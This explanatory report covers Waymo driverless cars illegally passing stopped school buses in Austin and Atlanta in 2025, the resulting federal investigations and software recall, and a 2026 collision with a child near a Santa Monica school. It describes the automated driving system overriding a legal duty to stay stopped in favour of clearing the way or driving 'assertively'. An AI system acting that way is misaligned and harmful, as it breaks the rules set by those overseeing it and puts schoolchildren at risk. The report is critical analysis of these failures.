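# Waymo robotaxis near schools: the Santa Monica child collision and the Austin school bus violations

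## Waymo, school bus law and the agencies that oversee driverless cars

From August 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's driverless taxis passing buses that had stopped for children. The violations continued after Waymo changed its software and filed a recall. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and she reported minor injuries. The same generation of Waymo's driving system controlled the cars in both places, and the same two federal agencies opened investigations into how it operates around schoolchildren.

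### The cars and the people who advise them

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which drive themselves with no human driver on board. The hardware and software that do the driving make up an automated driving system (ADS), which Waymo calls the Waymo Driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that investigates vehicle defects, opened its school bus investigation of Waymo on 17 October 2025. At that time, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), about 2,000 vehicles carried the fifth-generation system. Waymo's ADS had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding roughly two million a week.

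Waymo's cars drive enough miles that even a rare mistake recurs. NHTSA had only one media report, of a Waymo car that drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September. Based on the mileage and its contact with Waymo, the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo classifies its system as Level 4 on the driving automation scale set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but a person must stay fully engaged. At Level 3, the person may disengage but must take over when prompted. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a Level 4 system as one that does all the driving in certain circumstances with nobody ready to take over, so anyone in the car is a passenger. A Level 5 system does all the driving in all circumstances.

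Engineers call the places, times and conditions, such as weather, in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain. A company that doubts its cars' behavior near schools at drop-off time can exclude those streets and hours from the domain and keep the rest of the service running.

Inside its domain, the car's software continuously uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. It predicts what each nearby vehicle and person will do next, then chooses a path and speed accordingly. A wrong prediction can make the car move when it should stay stopped. For example, Waymo's cars have features to keep them from holding up buses and other "priority vehicles," and these features depend on estimating the other vehicle's intent. In a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report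 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced its school bus fault to a change in how the software made these estimates.

When the software cannot resolve a situation, the car can request remote assistance, meaning information or advice from a person elsewhere. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with oddly placed cones, where the car sends a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. An agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D rendering of what the car has detected, rewinds the video if needed, and answers. In harder cases, the agent can request a particular lane or propose a whole path. The software still monitors the road while it waits, evaluates the reply against what it detects, and keeps control of the vehicle throughout.

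Agents do not monitor the cars between requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Some work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, doubts that advice and driving are so distinct. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that one additional input can be enough to make someone a driver, and that a Waymo car might be said to drop to Level 2 for the tens of seconds in which it seeks help. Waymo is right that its agents have no wheel or pedals, but when the software cannot resolve a situation and sends them a yes-or-no question, their answer may well determine whether the car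 moves.

### The school bus rule and the cameras

The rule at issue in Austin is section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code. It requires drivers approaching from either direction to stop before reaching a school bus that has stopped on the road to pick up or drop off a student and is showing its visual signal. On Austin's buses, the signal is flashing red lights and a stop arm, which is a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Drivers may proceed only when the bus moves off, the bus driver signals them to go, or the visual signal ends. A car that stops and then sets off again while the lights are still flashing has therefore broken the law, and Waymo described this behavior in its recall.

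Oncoming traffic is exempt from stopping only if the bus is on a separate roadway, meaning that a physical barrier, a space closed to vehicles, or a dividing section built to keep traffic out lies between the two directions. A left-turn lane does not count, so on a street with two lanes each way and a turn lane down the middle, oncoming traffic still has to wait for the bus.

A first conviction carries a fine of $500 to $1,250. A second within five years carries a fine of $1,000 to $2,000, and the court may suspend the driver's license for up to six months. Under section 545.454, a robotaxi's ADS is the legal operator while it is engaged, and any citation goes to the vehicle's owner, which in these cases is Waymo. License suspension would have no effect because Texas requires no license for a car that is driving itself.

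Most of the Austin evidence comes from a milder procedure that uses stop-arm cameras. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD), which runs the city's public schools, their buses and a school police force, contracts with BusPatrol for the cameras. According to Austin ISD's *Stop-Arm Camera Program*, the system can detect a vehicle that passes while the stop arm is out. It photographs the vehicle, its license plate and the extended arm, records a video, and uploads everything for processing. District police then review the material and approve or reject the violation.

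If they approve it, the registered owner gets a notice of a $300 civil fine under the city code. Austin ISD tells owners that the fine does not go on a driving record and that not paying it cannot lead to an arrest warrant. Owners can contest the fine before an independent hearing officer. The process relies on the license plate, so it works the same way for a driverless car.

Austin ISD's stop-arm camera program began in 2016, after the city council passed an ordinance allowing it, and had produced about 97,000 citations when FOX 7 Austin published *All Austin ISD buses will have stop-arm cameras for 2025-26 school year*. About 300 of the district's 551 buses had cameras then, and the rest were due to get them for the new school year. If that work finished on schedule, the district nearly doubled its chances of catching a violation just before the Waymo cases began to accumulate, which makes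 comparisons with earlier years difficult.

Comparing Austin with other cities is even harder. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that the reports come mainly from Austin because Austin has the cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to see a violation. A low count elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that the cars behaved better there.

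### What the federal agencies can do

NHTSA's main tool for dealing with faulty cars already on the road is the defect investigation. *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), published by the agency, describes the steps. The legal test is whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury if a crash happens. Investigators screen complaints, manufacturers' data and news reports, and rank each hazard by severity and frequency. If the evidence looks sufficient, they open a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, and write to the manufacturer requesting technical documents and records of similar incidents.

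NHTSA investigators can then close the case or escalate it to an engineering analysis, which may involve further requests for information and physical testing. If the evidence shows a defect and the manufacturer still has not acted, NHTSA can send a letter requesting a recall. As a last resort, it can make a formal finding of a defect and order a recall.

A manufacturer must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of when it knew or should have known about it. That report, which includes a plan for a remedy, starts a recall. An investigation that finds a defect ordinarily ends with the manufacturer filing this report. In 2019 NHTSA handled 966 recalls and opened only 37 investigations. Waymo owns its whole fleet and updates it remotely, so its December 2025 recall did not require taking cars to a dealer. The recall gave notice of a software change that every affected car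 already had.

If NHTSA doubts that a recall's remedy works, it can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the recall fixed the defect. It opened one into Waymo's school bus recall in November 2026. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* sets target times of eight months each for a preliminary evaluation and a recall query, and 18 months for an engineering analysis. Those times are long for a problem that recurs on school mornings, and the cars normally stay in service meanwhile.

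NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles under its Standing General Order, the current version of which took effect on 16 June 2025. If the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before a crash until its end, the company must report the crash within five days if someone is killed or taken to a hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an air bag deploys or a vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes with property damage can go into a monthly report. Companies that report late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

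The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so a company has no duty under it to report a robotaxi that drives past a stop arm while children are boarding but touches nothing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists a report under the order as the reason for the Santa Monica investigation, and Waymo had told the agency about the collision on the day it happened. The notice for the school bus investigation instead lists "Media Reports." NHTSA can demand records of near misses and traffic violations once it has opened an investigation, but it can open one only after someone has noticed such incidents.

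The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that determines the probable cause of an accident or incident. It cannot order changes, but it recommends them to those who could make them, such as companies, regulators or school districts. It announced the same aim for both Waymo cases in its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) and *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo is a party to both investigations, alongside Austin ISD in the school bus case and the Santa Monica police in the collision case.

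Koopman expected the final report on the school buses to take 12 to 24 months. He also noted that NHTSA has a poor record of acting on the NTSB's advice. A 2021 list shows six recommendations on automated vehicles and related matters, going back to 2015, for which the NTSB rated the response of NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable. He still thinks the investigations are worthwhile, because they publicize lessons that other robotaxi companies need and that Waymo would otherwise keep secret.

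### Texas, California and their cities in autumn 2025

Texas used to let companies operate driverless cars without a permit. Each car had to be capable of obeying traffic law, carry a recording device, be able to stop safely after a failure, meet federal standards, and be registered and insured. State law also barred cities and other local bodies from regulating automated vehicles, and the deleted words in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) show that it barred state agencies too until 2025. The bill created a state authorization that the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) can suspend. It took effect on 1 September 2025, but TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* gives 28 May 2026 as the date the authorization requirement became enforceable.

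For nearly all of the school year in question, Waymo had no state authorization for Texas to revoke. Police could write tickets and Austin ISD could send $300 notices. The city and the district could ask Waymo to keep its cars off a street or out of service during bus hours, but they could not order it to. Koopman objected that a human who broke the school bus rule dozens of times would probably have lost their license, while Waymo had faced no discernible consequence from the state.

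California required Waymo to have two permits. The California DMV (2021) granted the first, a deployment permit, on 30 September 2021. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issues the second, and its rules for charging fares build on the DMV's permits, according to its letter to Waymo (CPUC, 2026). Cities issue neither permit. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's transportation agency, a permit for driving without a safety driver covers a designated area under conditions that the operator identifies, so the company draws up its own operational design domain and the state approves it.

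The DMV can also withdraw permits. State regulations provide for 30 days' written notice before a suspension, but the department can act immediately when it sees an unreasonable risk to public safety, according to a DMV statement quoted by Government Fleet. It used that power in October 2023 against Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reported that the DMV had first asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated two crashes.

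California had less power than Texas to enforce ordinary traffic laws against driverless cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, pulled over a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but let it go because state law allowed them to cite only a driver for a moving violation. The department wrote in a post carried by Newsday (2025) that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'." ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025) reported that a law allowing officers to cite the operating company was due to take effect in July 2026.

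## August to November 2025: bus cameras in Austin record violations

### The Atlanta bus and the federal investigation

Waymo's trouble with school buses became public in Atlanta, about a month after cameras in Austin recorded their first violation. On the afternoon of 22 September 2025, a woman filmed a driverless Waymo car going around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The local station WXIA-TV aired the video, according to NPR (2025).

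The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Its crossing control arm was also extended, a bar at the front that makes children walk far enough ahead of the bus for the driver to see them. According to NHTSA, the Waymo car came from a side street on the right of the bus, where students were getting off, and at first it stopped. It then turned briefly right to clear the front corner of the bus and left to cross in front of it, passing the control arm and coming close to the students. It then turned further left and drove past the whole left side of the bus, including the stop arm. The car had no safety operator on board.

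Waymo said that the bus had partly blocked the driveway its car was leaving, and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. This may well be true of the start of the maneuver, since the stop arm is on the left of a bus and the car came from the right. The explanation is less convincing for the rest of the maneuver, when the car crossed in front of the bus and drove along the side with the stop arm. Waymo also said that the car had kept a safe distance from the children, which suggests that it had detected them, and a human driver who saw children stepping off a school bus would hardly need the stop sign to know that the bus was unloading. *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus* (O'Kane, 2025) reports that the company did not immediately answer when asked whether the car could see the students or the control arm.

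Georgia had toughened its penalties for passing a stopped school bus the year before, after a vehicle killed eight-year-old Addy Pierce as she crossed the street to her bus. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Car Illegally Passes Stopped School Bus in Atlanta* reported the reactions of two legislators behind that law. Representative Clint Crowe noted that most traffic penalties are fines or license suspensions, which are designed for human drivers, and he thought the maximum fine of $1,000 was too low for a manufacturer. Senator Rick Williams wanted driverless cars off the road until someone worked out how to handle them.

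Although the Atlanta car had hit nobody, NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25013 on 17 October and announced it the following Monday. The agency planned to examine how Waymo had designed its system to comply with school bus laws and how well the system complied in practice. It also planned to look for other incidents, because it judged that earlier ones were likely.

Later counts supported that judgment. A spokesperson for Atlanta's schools told Education Week (2026) that the district had recorded nine Waymo violations since May 2025. Austin's cameras had recorded about a dozen by the end of October. On the day of NHTSA's announcement, Waymo said that it had already sent its cars software updates to improve their performance, the first of several such assurances.

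### What the Austin cameras had recorded

News of the Atlanta incident led Austin ISD to review its own footage. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo cars. He said the review revealed both that violations had occurred and "the egregious nature of the violations."

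The district had been mailing Waymo citations for these incidents, but nobody there had spotted the pattern, possibly because there were so many cases. The district mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations between August and late November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, which carried reporting by the Austin station KXAN. About one in 350 went to Waymo. Staff at BusPatrol, the camera contractor, filter the clips before district police review them, as Pickford explained in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. A reviewer who sees thousands of clips, one at a time, could easily miss that the same company owns several of the cars.

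Waymo was better placed to notice because it received all the citations for its cars. Pickford told The Texas Tribune that the company must have known what its cars were doing, since it paid each ticket on time. According to Waymo's account, published by NHTSA, its engineers were investigating "increased rates" of such events in October. The phrase implies that the company had been tracking these events and that some had occurred before the increase.

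The videos KXAN obtained show more than one kind of failure. In some, the car did not stop for the bus. In others, it drove past the first of the bus's two stop arms and halted abruptly alongside the bus, before the second. In still others, the car stopped briefly, then drove around the bus seconds later with the stop arm still out. Children were visible in six of the videos KXAN reviewed.

Waymo described the fault more narrowly, as cars that first slowed or stopped for a bus but then set off too early. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objects that in the footage many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down, and at least one stopped only when it was almost past the bus. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a school bus like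 a stop sign and that some did not stop at all. A camera on the bus might miss a car slowing further back, so the footage cannot rule out that the cars reacted in some way, but slowing down does not satisfy the law.

Waymo also said that its cars had "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle." But the rule exists partly because children near a bus can enter a car's path without warning. In an interview for *Waymo responds to safety concerns amid investigation into incidents caught on school* (McCarthy, 2025), Waymo product director Vishay Nihalani conceded that "just operating safely isn't enough" because the cars also had to follow the rules of the road.

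### The 19 violations

On 29 October, when the district knew of 12 violations, it wrote to Waymo asking the company to fix the problem immediately and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines, enough to cover seven citations at $300 each. Three weeks later, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) put the total at 19. All 19 occurred between the first day of school and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

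| Date in 2025 | What happened | Violations known to the district |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August | The school year begins, and cameras record the first violation within the week | |
| Mid-September | Waymo widely deploys the software release that it later blamed | |
| 25 September | Date of the earliest citation that Waymo later tied to that software | |
| 29 October | The district first writes to Waymo | 12 |
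| 5 November | Waymo tells the district about software updates and begins installing them | |
| 12 November | A Waymo car passes a bus in north Austin as students cross the street | |
| 14 November | A Waymo car passes a bus on South First Street with a student still in the road | |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes updating its fleet | |
| 18 November | The district emails Waymo | 16 |
| 20 November | The district demands a pause | 19 |

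The district learned of some violations days after they happened. It learned of three between 18 and 20 November, though the latest of the 19 violations had happened on 14 November. The two it added between its October letter and Waymo's reply on 5 November may also be older violations that took time to process.

The violation on South First Street is the most serious the district described. The car stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student had crossed the other lane. It continued through a crosswalk and an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped. This narrowly fits Waymo's statement that nobody was in the car's path, because the student had just left it, but a child who dropped something or turned back for a friend would have been in front of a moving car.

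The body of the district's letter does not break down the 19 violations by date, so it is unclear how many came before mid-September, when Waymo's new software reached most of its cars. At least one did, in the first week of school. Waymo tied only 12 citations to the software fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. If all 12 were from Austin, some or all of the district's other seven violations could be earlier. A car that passed a bus before it had the new software must have done so for another reason, which an update aimed at the new fault might not fix. However, a few cars may have received the release soon after its date of 20 August, so even an early violation does not prove there was another cause. Atlanta's count, which goes back to May, is a stronger sign that the problem was older than the release.

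Five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which the district said had reassured it that "certain software updates were in place to resolve the issue." The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required." The complaint about speed is easier to support. Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November, and all five violations happened by 14 November, so some or all of those cars may still have had the old software. The violations show that Waymo's reassurance was premature, but they are weak evidence of whether the update worked.

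Waymo told the district on 17 November that it had fixed the problem, so violations after that date are a fairer test of the fix. The cameras recorded a 20th violation on 1 December, according to Community Impact. A year later, NHTSA began reviewing whether the remedy was adequate and said that most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

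Waymo averaged 1.5 violations a week over the whole period, as the district reported, but the rate rose from about 1.3 a week for the 14 violations up to 5 November to nearly four a week for the five in the following nine days. Five incidents are too few to show that the cars were getting worse, and Waymo might have had more cars on the road near buses. Still, the district saw violations become more frequent just after Waymo had told it that a fix was in place.

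### The demand for a pause

In its letter of 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo immediately stop operating during school bus runs, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The pause was to last until Waymo had completed "more in-depth software updates" and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district could not order a pause itself, but it wanted an answer by the close of business that day and said it was considering all its legal options.

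Waymo wrote back the same day to ask for an in-person meeting with the district's leaders. The company already met monthly with Austin's police and other local bodies, including the district's police force. At those meetings, city officers had told Waymo that its cars sometimes failed to follow an officer's directions if the traffic light was green.

Waymo refused to pause. Pickford told The Texas Tribune that at a meeting in November, Waymo's representatives rejected the district's view that the cars posed a threat to students. He had earlier told FOX 7 Austin, "They disagreed with our risk assessment and declined that request." Waymo was less direct when KXAN asked whether it would agree to the pause, saying that it believed its updates had meaningfully improved performance. It gave the station no figures for how often its cars had passed buses before or after the updates.

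NHTSA learned of the district's letter within days. On 24 November Tanya Topka, director of the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Matthew Schwall, Waymo's director of safety and incident management. In the email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), she asked whether Waymo had stopped operating during the hours in question or planned to. She also asked whether it had developed or installed a suitable software fix and, if so, whether it would file a recall for that fix.

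In the email, Topka did not tell Waymo to pause, but the question about a recall was awkward for the company. Waymo had decided on 30 October to send out a fix ahead of its normal release schedule, and every affected car had it by the time Topka wrote. If the old behavior was a safety defect, Waymo had arguably missed the five-day deadline for reporting it. On 2 December, eight days after the email, Waymo's safety board decided to file a recall. Waymo does not mention Topka's questions in its chronology of that decision, though the timing suggests that they influenced it.

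NHTSA followed up on 3 December with a formal request for records, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It covers every occasion on which a Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading, unloading, or preparing to do either, not only those when the car first stopped and then set off again. The agency asked when the software or a remote assistance agent could allow a car to pass a stopped bus. It also requested video of each incident, all citations and similar correspondence from school districts and police, and the number of times each car had ever encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, nobody outside Waymo could calculate the failure rate behind the 19 violations in Austin. Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to reply.

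## December 2025: the software fault and the recall

Late on Friday 5 December, two days after NHTSA requested records, Waymo announced that it would recall the software in its robotaxis. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better," according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Waymo also said that the software it had already installed was good enough and that it would not suspend service, despite the district's request. In the recall report it filed on 10 December, Waymo explained why the cars drove past the buses, but its explanation fits some of the recorded violations much better than others.

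### Why a stopped car drove off

Waymo's cars are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include both public buses and school buses. This makes sense when a city bus needs to pull out from a stop, because a robotaxi in front of it can block the whole street. But when a school bus is loading, other vehicles must stay where they are.

According to Waymo's recall report, published by NHTSA, the car correctly detected the school bus and slowed or stopped for it. While the car was yielding, its software kept predicting what the vehicles around it would do. In some cases the software determined that the car might be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

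The feature that clears the way existed before the fault appeared. Waymo traced the change in behavior to its software release of 20 August, which altered how the system predicted other road users' intentions. According to Waymo, cars started to treat themselves as obstacles to a bus they had stopped for only with that release. This kind of fault is easy to miss in testing, because the older feature had not caused the problem before and the new prediction method may well have been better in most traffic.

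Waymo does not explain why the software treated the cars as being in the way. Koopman points out that a loading bus stays stopped until its driver closes the door and turns off the signals, so nobody needs to make room for it. He adds that the cars that stopped and then went were generally not moving out of a bus's way. An oncoming car on the far side of a turn lane, for example, is hardly in the way of a bus at the opposite curb. If Waymo's account is right, the software badly misread these scenes. That is possible, but outsiders can't check it without seeing what the software predicted at the time.

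After the remedy, the software was supposed to put staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out above clearing the way. Waymo wrote that the same update included other, unspecified improvements around school buses. The change in priorities can help only if the software recognizes that the bus's signals are on. A car that mistook the bus for an ordinary stopped vehicle could still drive around it.

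### From the first known event to the filing

The new release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known case of the fault.

The filmed incident in Atlanta happened on the same day, but Waymo does not say in the recall report whether it was the same event. If it was, Waymo's two explanations are hard to reconcile. The company had said that the Atlanta car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, but the recalled fault affects a car that is already yielding to the bus. The two may be separate events, since NHTSA described the Atlanta car as stopping at first.

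Waymo's engineers diagnosed the fault in October. On 30 October, the day after Austin ISD first wrote to the company, Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved the update that the cars received between 5 and 17 November. The committee also began analyzing the behavior's comparative risk. Before Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, it looked at figures on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

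The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, which were all the cars capable of driverless operation that had run the software between the August release and the November one. Waymo estimated that every one of them had the defect. All of them already had the update, so the recall did not change how they drove with respect to this fault. Waymo had no outside owners to notify.

The December recall's remedy was the November software update, but several accounts treat the two as separate fixes. In January, Austin ISD complained of violations "even after the November software update and December software recall," in a statement carried by School Transportation News. Koopman likewise counted the recall as a second failed fix. Waymo may well have tried twice by the end of November, since it had mentioned some earlier updates in October, after the Atlanta video.

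Waymo had also updated its cars before issuing an earlier recall. In May 2025 it recalled software that had let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers, about five months after it had finished the update, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Another recall also involved a bad prediction, of how a towed vehicle would move.

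A recall of this kind still has some value. It required Waymo to describe the defect and give the dates of its decisions in a public document. Waymo also formally told NHTSA through the recall that the problem was fixed, and the agency could hold it to that.

### Violations the fault does not explain

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than half of the 25 violations on record by 14 November (19 in Austin and six in Atlanta). Waymo may not yet have received or analyzed every citation when it filed, which could explain part of the gap.

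Waymo puts the first known event on 22 September, nearly five weeks into Austin's school year. But cameras in Austin had already recorded a violation in the first week of classes, and Atlanta's count goes back to May, before the August release. Either the earlier violations had another cause, or Waymo is wrong about when the fault first appeared.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution obtained footage of all six Atlanta cases. In at least three, a Waymo car crossed a double yellow line to go around a school bus. In the others, the car slowed or stopped briefly and then continued. The crossings may be another kind of failure, since they look more like overtaking an obstacle than getting out of a bus's way.

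Koopman's objection that many of the cars never visibly stopped or slowed is also a problem for the recall explanation. That explanation does not require a full stop, since Waymo wrote that the fault affected cars that were "stopped or stopping," and its first example is a car that slowed to 5 mph without stopping. But it does not easily account for a car that braked only when it was already alongside the bus, because the fault is supposed to make a yielding car go, and that car drove on and then braked.

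On 1 December, a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus while students were boarding. By Waymo's account, every affected car had already had the update for two weeks, so this violation is better evidence about the fix than the five during the rollout. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that the bus had been stopped with its red lights on "for nearly a full minute" when the car passed, which rules out the explanation that the signals had only just come on.

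Sneed concluded that the programming changes had not resolved the issue. Waymo repeated that the changes had improved performance, and now said that its cars did better than human drivers. Sneed and Waymo could both be right, since the changes could have reduced how often the cars passed buses without eliminating the problem.

It is less clear whether the recalled fault remained after the update, which may have fixed it but left another. WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) describes a December video, possibly of the same incident, in which a Waymo car drives past the bus and stops briefly only after committing the violation. The recall report describes a different sequence. The difference matters for judging Waymo, because a company that has fixed the wrong fault, or only one of several, needs to diagnose the problem again.

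The district seems to have shown Waymo the 1 December video before the company announced the recall. Waymo's 10 December report does not mention the incident, and its list of related citations ends on 14 November. Perhaps Waymo's engineers had not finished analyzing the incident. If they had, and had found a different cause, then Waymo knew when it filed the report that its cars had a problem with school buses that the remedy did not address. Nearly a year later NHTSA was still trying to find out what had caused the incidents that occurred after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

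### Assertive driving and end-to-end learning

A rival explanation appeared in The Wall Street Journal on 2 December, the day Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars that had begun to drive noticeably less politely. The article does not mention school buses, but some of the behavior it describes also appears in the Austin and Atlanta footage. A pedestrian in San Francisco told Katherine Bindley that a Waymo car had started accelerating as soon as he was past the front of it.

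Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt busy streets. He gave the example of a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. Drivers are not supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they are not supposed to obstruct traffic either, and a human would go around. Waymo's cars had learned to do the same. A car that failed to recognize a school bus with its signals on might treat the bus like the truck.

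Other outlets soon connected Waymo's driving style to the school bus violations. Futurism's *Straight Bussin* discussed the Austin dispute alongside Waymo's move to more aggressive driving, and The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) suggested that the cars were picking up dangerous human habits.

The recall report gives this idea some support, since the fault came from a feature meant to stop the cars from holding up traffic. But Waymo blamed the way the software predicted other vehicles' intentions, and wrote that the feature had been there all along. Ludwick did not say when the cars became more assertive, and he would not discuss particular cases of rule-breaking. The link is plausible, but it can't be confirmed without Waymo's internal records.

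Wendy Ju, a Cornell Tech professor who studies how people and robots interact, told The Verge that driving around school buses often means making a judgment call between different things a driver is supposed to do. This is true of much city driving, and the recalled fault is an example, since the aim of not blocking the bus overrode the aim of staying stopped. But once a car has recognized a loading bus on an undivided road, the law requires it to wait. Koopman calls passing a bus in that situation one of the most clear-cut safety violations there is, and he is right that the rule itself should be easy for a driving system to follow. Recognizing the signals in all weather and from every angle could be harder.

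Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, suspects a deeper change in how Waymo builds its software. Older self-driving systems are modular, with separate parts that detect and classify objects and explicit safety rules that govern how the car responds. In end-to-end learning, a single model turns data from all the sensors directly into driving decisions, using patterns learned from large amounts of human driving. This can make the driving feel more natural to passengers and other drivers, but it leaves engineers with no single line of code that requires the car to stop for school buses.

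Cummings told The Verge that the incidents had "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture." Koopman had speculated the same, and had predicted for some time that end-to-end learning would do well in ordinary driving but be hard to control when engineers tried to fix rare cases. He also concludes that, because most of Waymo's 100 million miles were driven on earlier versions of the software, they are weaker evidence of how the current version will behave than Waymo suggests.

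This last point holds whatever the architecture, because Waymo says that a software release introduced a dangerous behavior its cars had not shown before. The claim about end-to-end learning is less well supported. Waymo says publicly that it combines the two approaches, and neither Cummings nor Koopman claims to know what changed inside its software. Waymo described a remedy in which staying still for a school bus takes priority over clearing the way. That sounds more like a rule added to a modular system than the retraining of one large model, but the description in the recall form is brief and could fit either.

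### What NHTSA asked and what Waymo has made public

In its letter of 3 December, a week before the filing, NHTSA asked about much of what the recall report leaves out, and remote assistance is the clearest example. NHTSA wanted to know when an agent could let a car pass a stopped bus and when the car had requested help in each incident. It also asked for all video of the agents' involvement.

Waymo's recall report does not mention remote assistance. But on 12 January, according to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and then drove past it after a remote agent wrongly answered "No" when asked whether the bus had active signals. Programming the car to stay stopped for a bus with flashing lights would not prevent this if the software relies on an agent's answer about whether the lights are on.

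The agency also asked for a reconstruction of each incident, showing the car's planned path alongside the movements it had predicted for everyone around it, and for a short explanation of each decision. Investigators could then test the recall explanation case by case. The records should contain some sign of whether, for example, a car moved off because its software had determined that it was blocking the bus, or because the software never registered the stop arm.

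NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, where the car had operated, and since when. It also asked whether the cars' approach to school buses varied from city to city, and whether Waymo had taken any car off the road after an incident. The request covered relevant design changes since March 2020 and any planned for the next 120 days. If Waymo failed to answer fully, it could face the same daily fines as for a late crash report, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

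Very little of this has become public. NHTSA's rules let a company request confidential treatment for business information if it also submits a redacted version. The closest thing to a public answer on bus encounters is Peña's statement to KXAN on 23 January that Waymo's cars safely navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly across the United States," quoted by Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

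That could mean 2,000 or 9,000. Peña did not say how many of these encounters were in Austin, or how many involved a bus with its signals on. When NHTSA opened its review of the recall in November 2026, it marked both Waymo's count of incidents and the overall total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) pointed out. The public therefore can't work out how often the cars failed, before or after the update.

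### Seven buses in a parking lot

In early December, while NHTSA waited for Waymo's answers, Austin ISD's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered the company school buses and a parking lot for further tests. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that his staff complied with every request Waymo made during the four-hour session.

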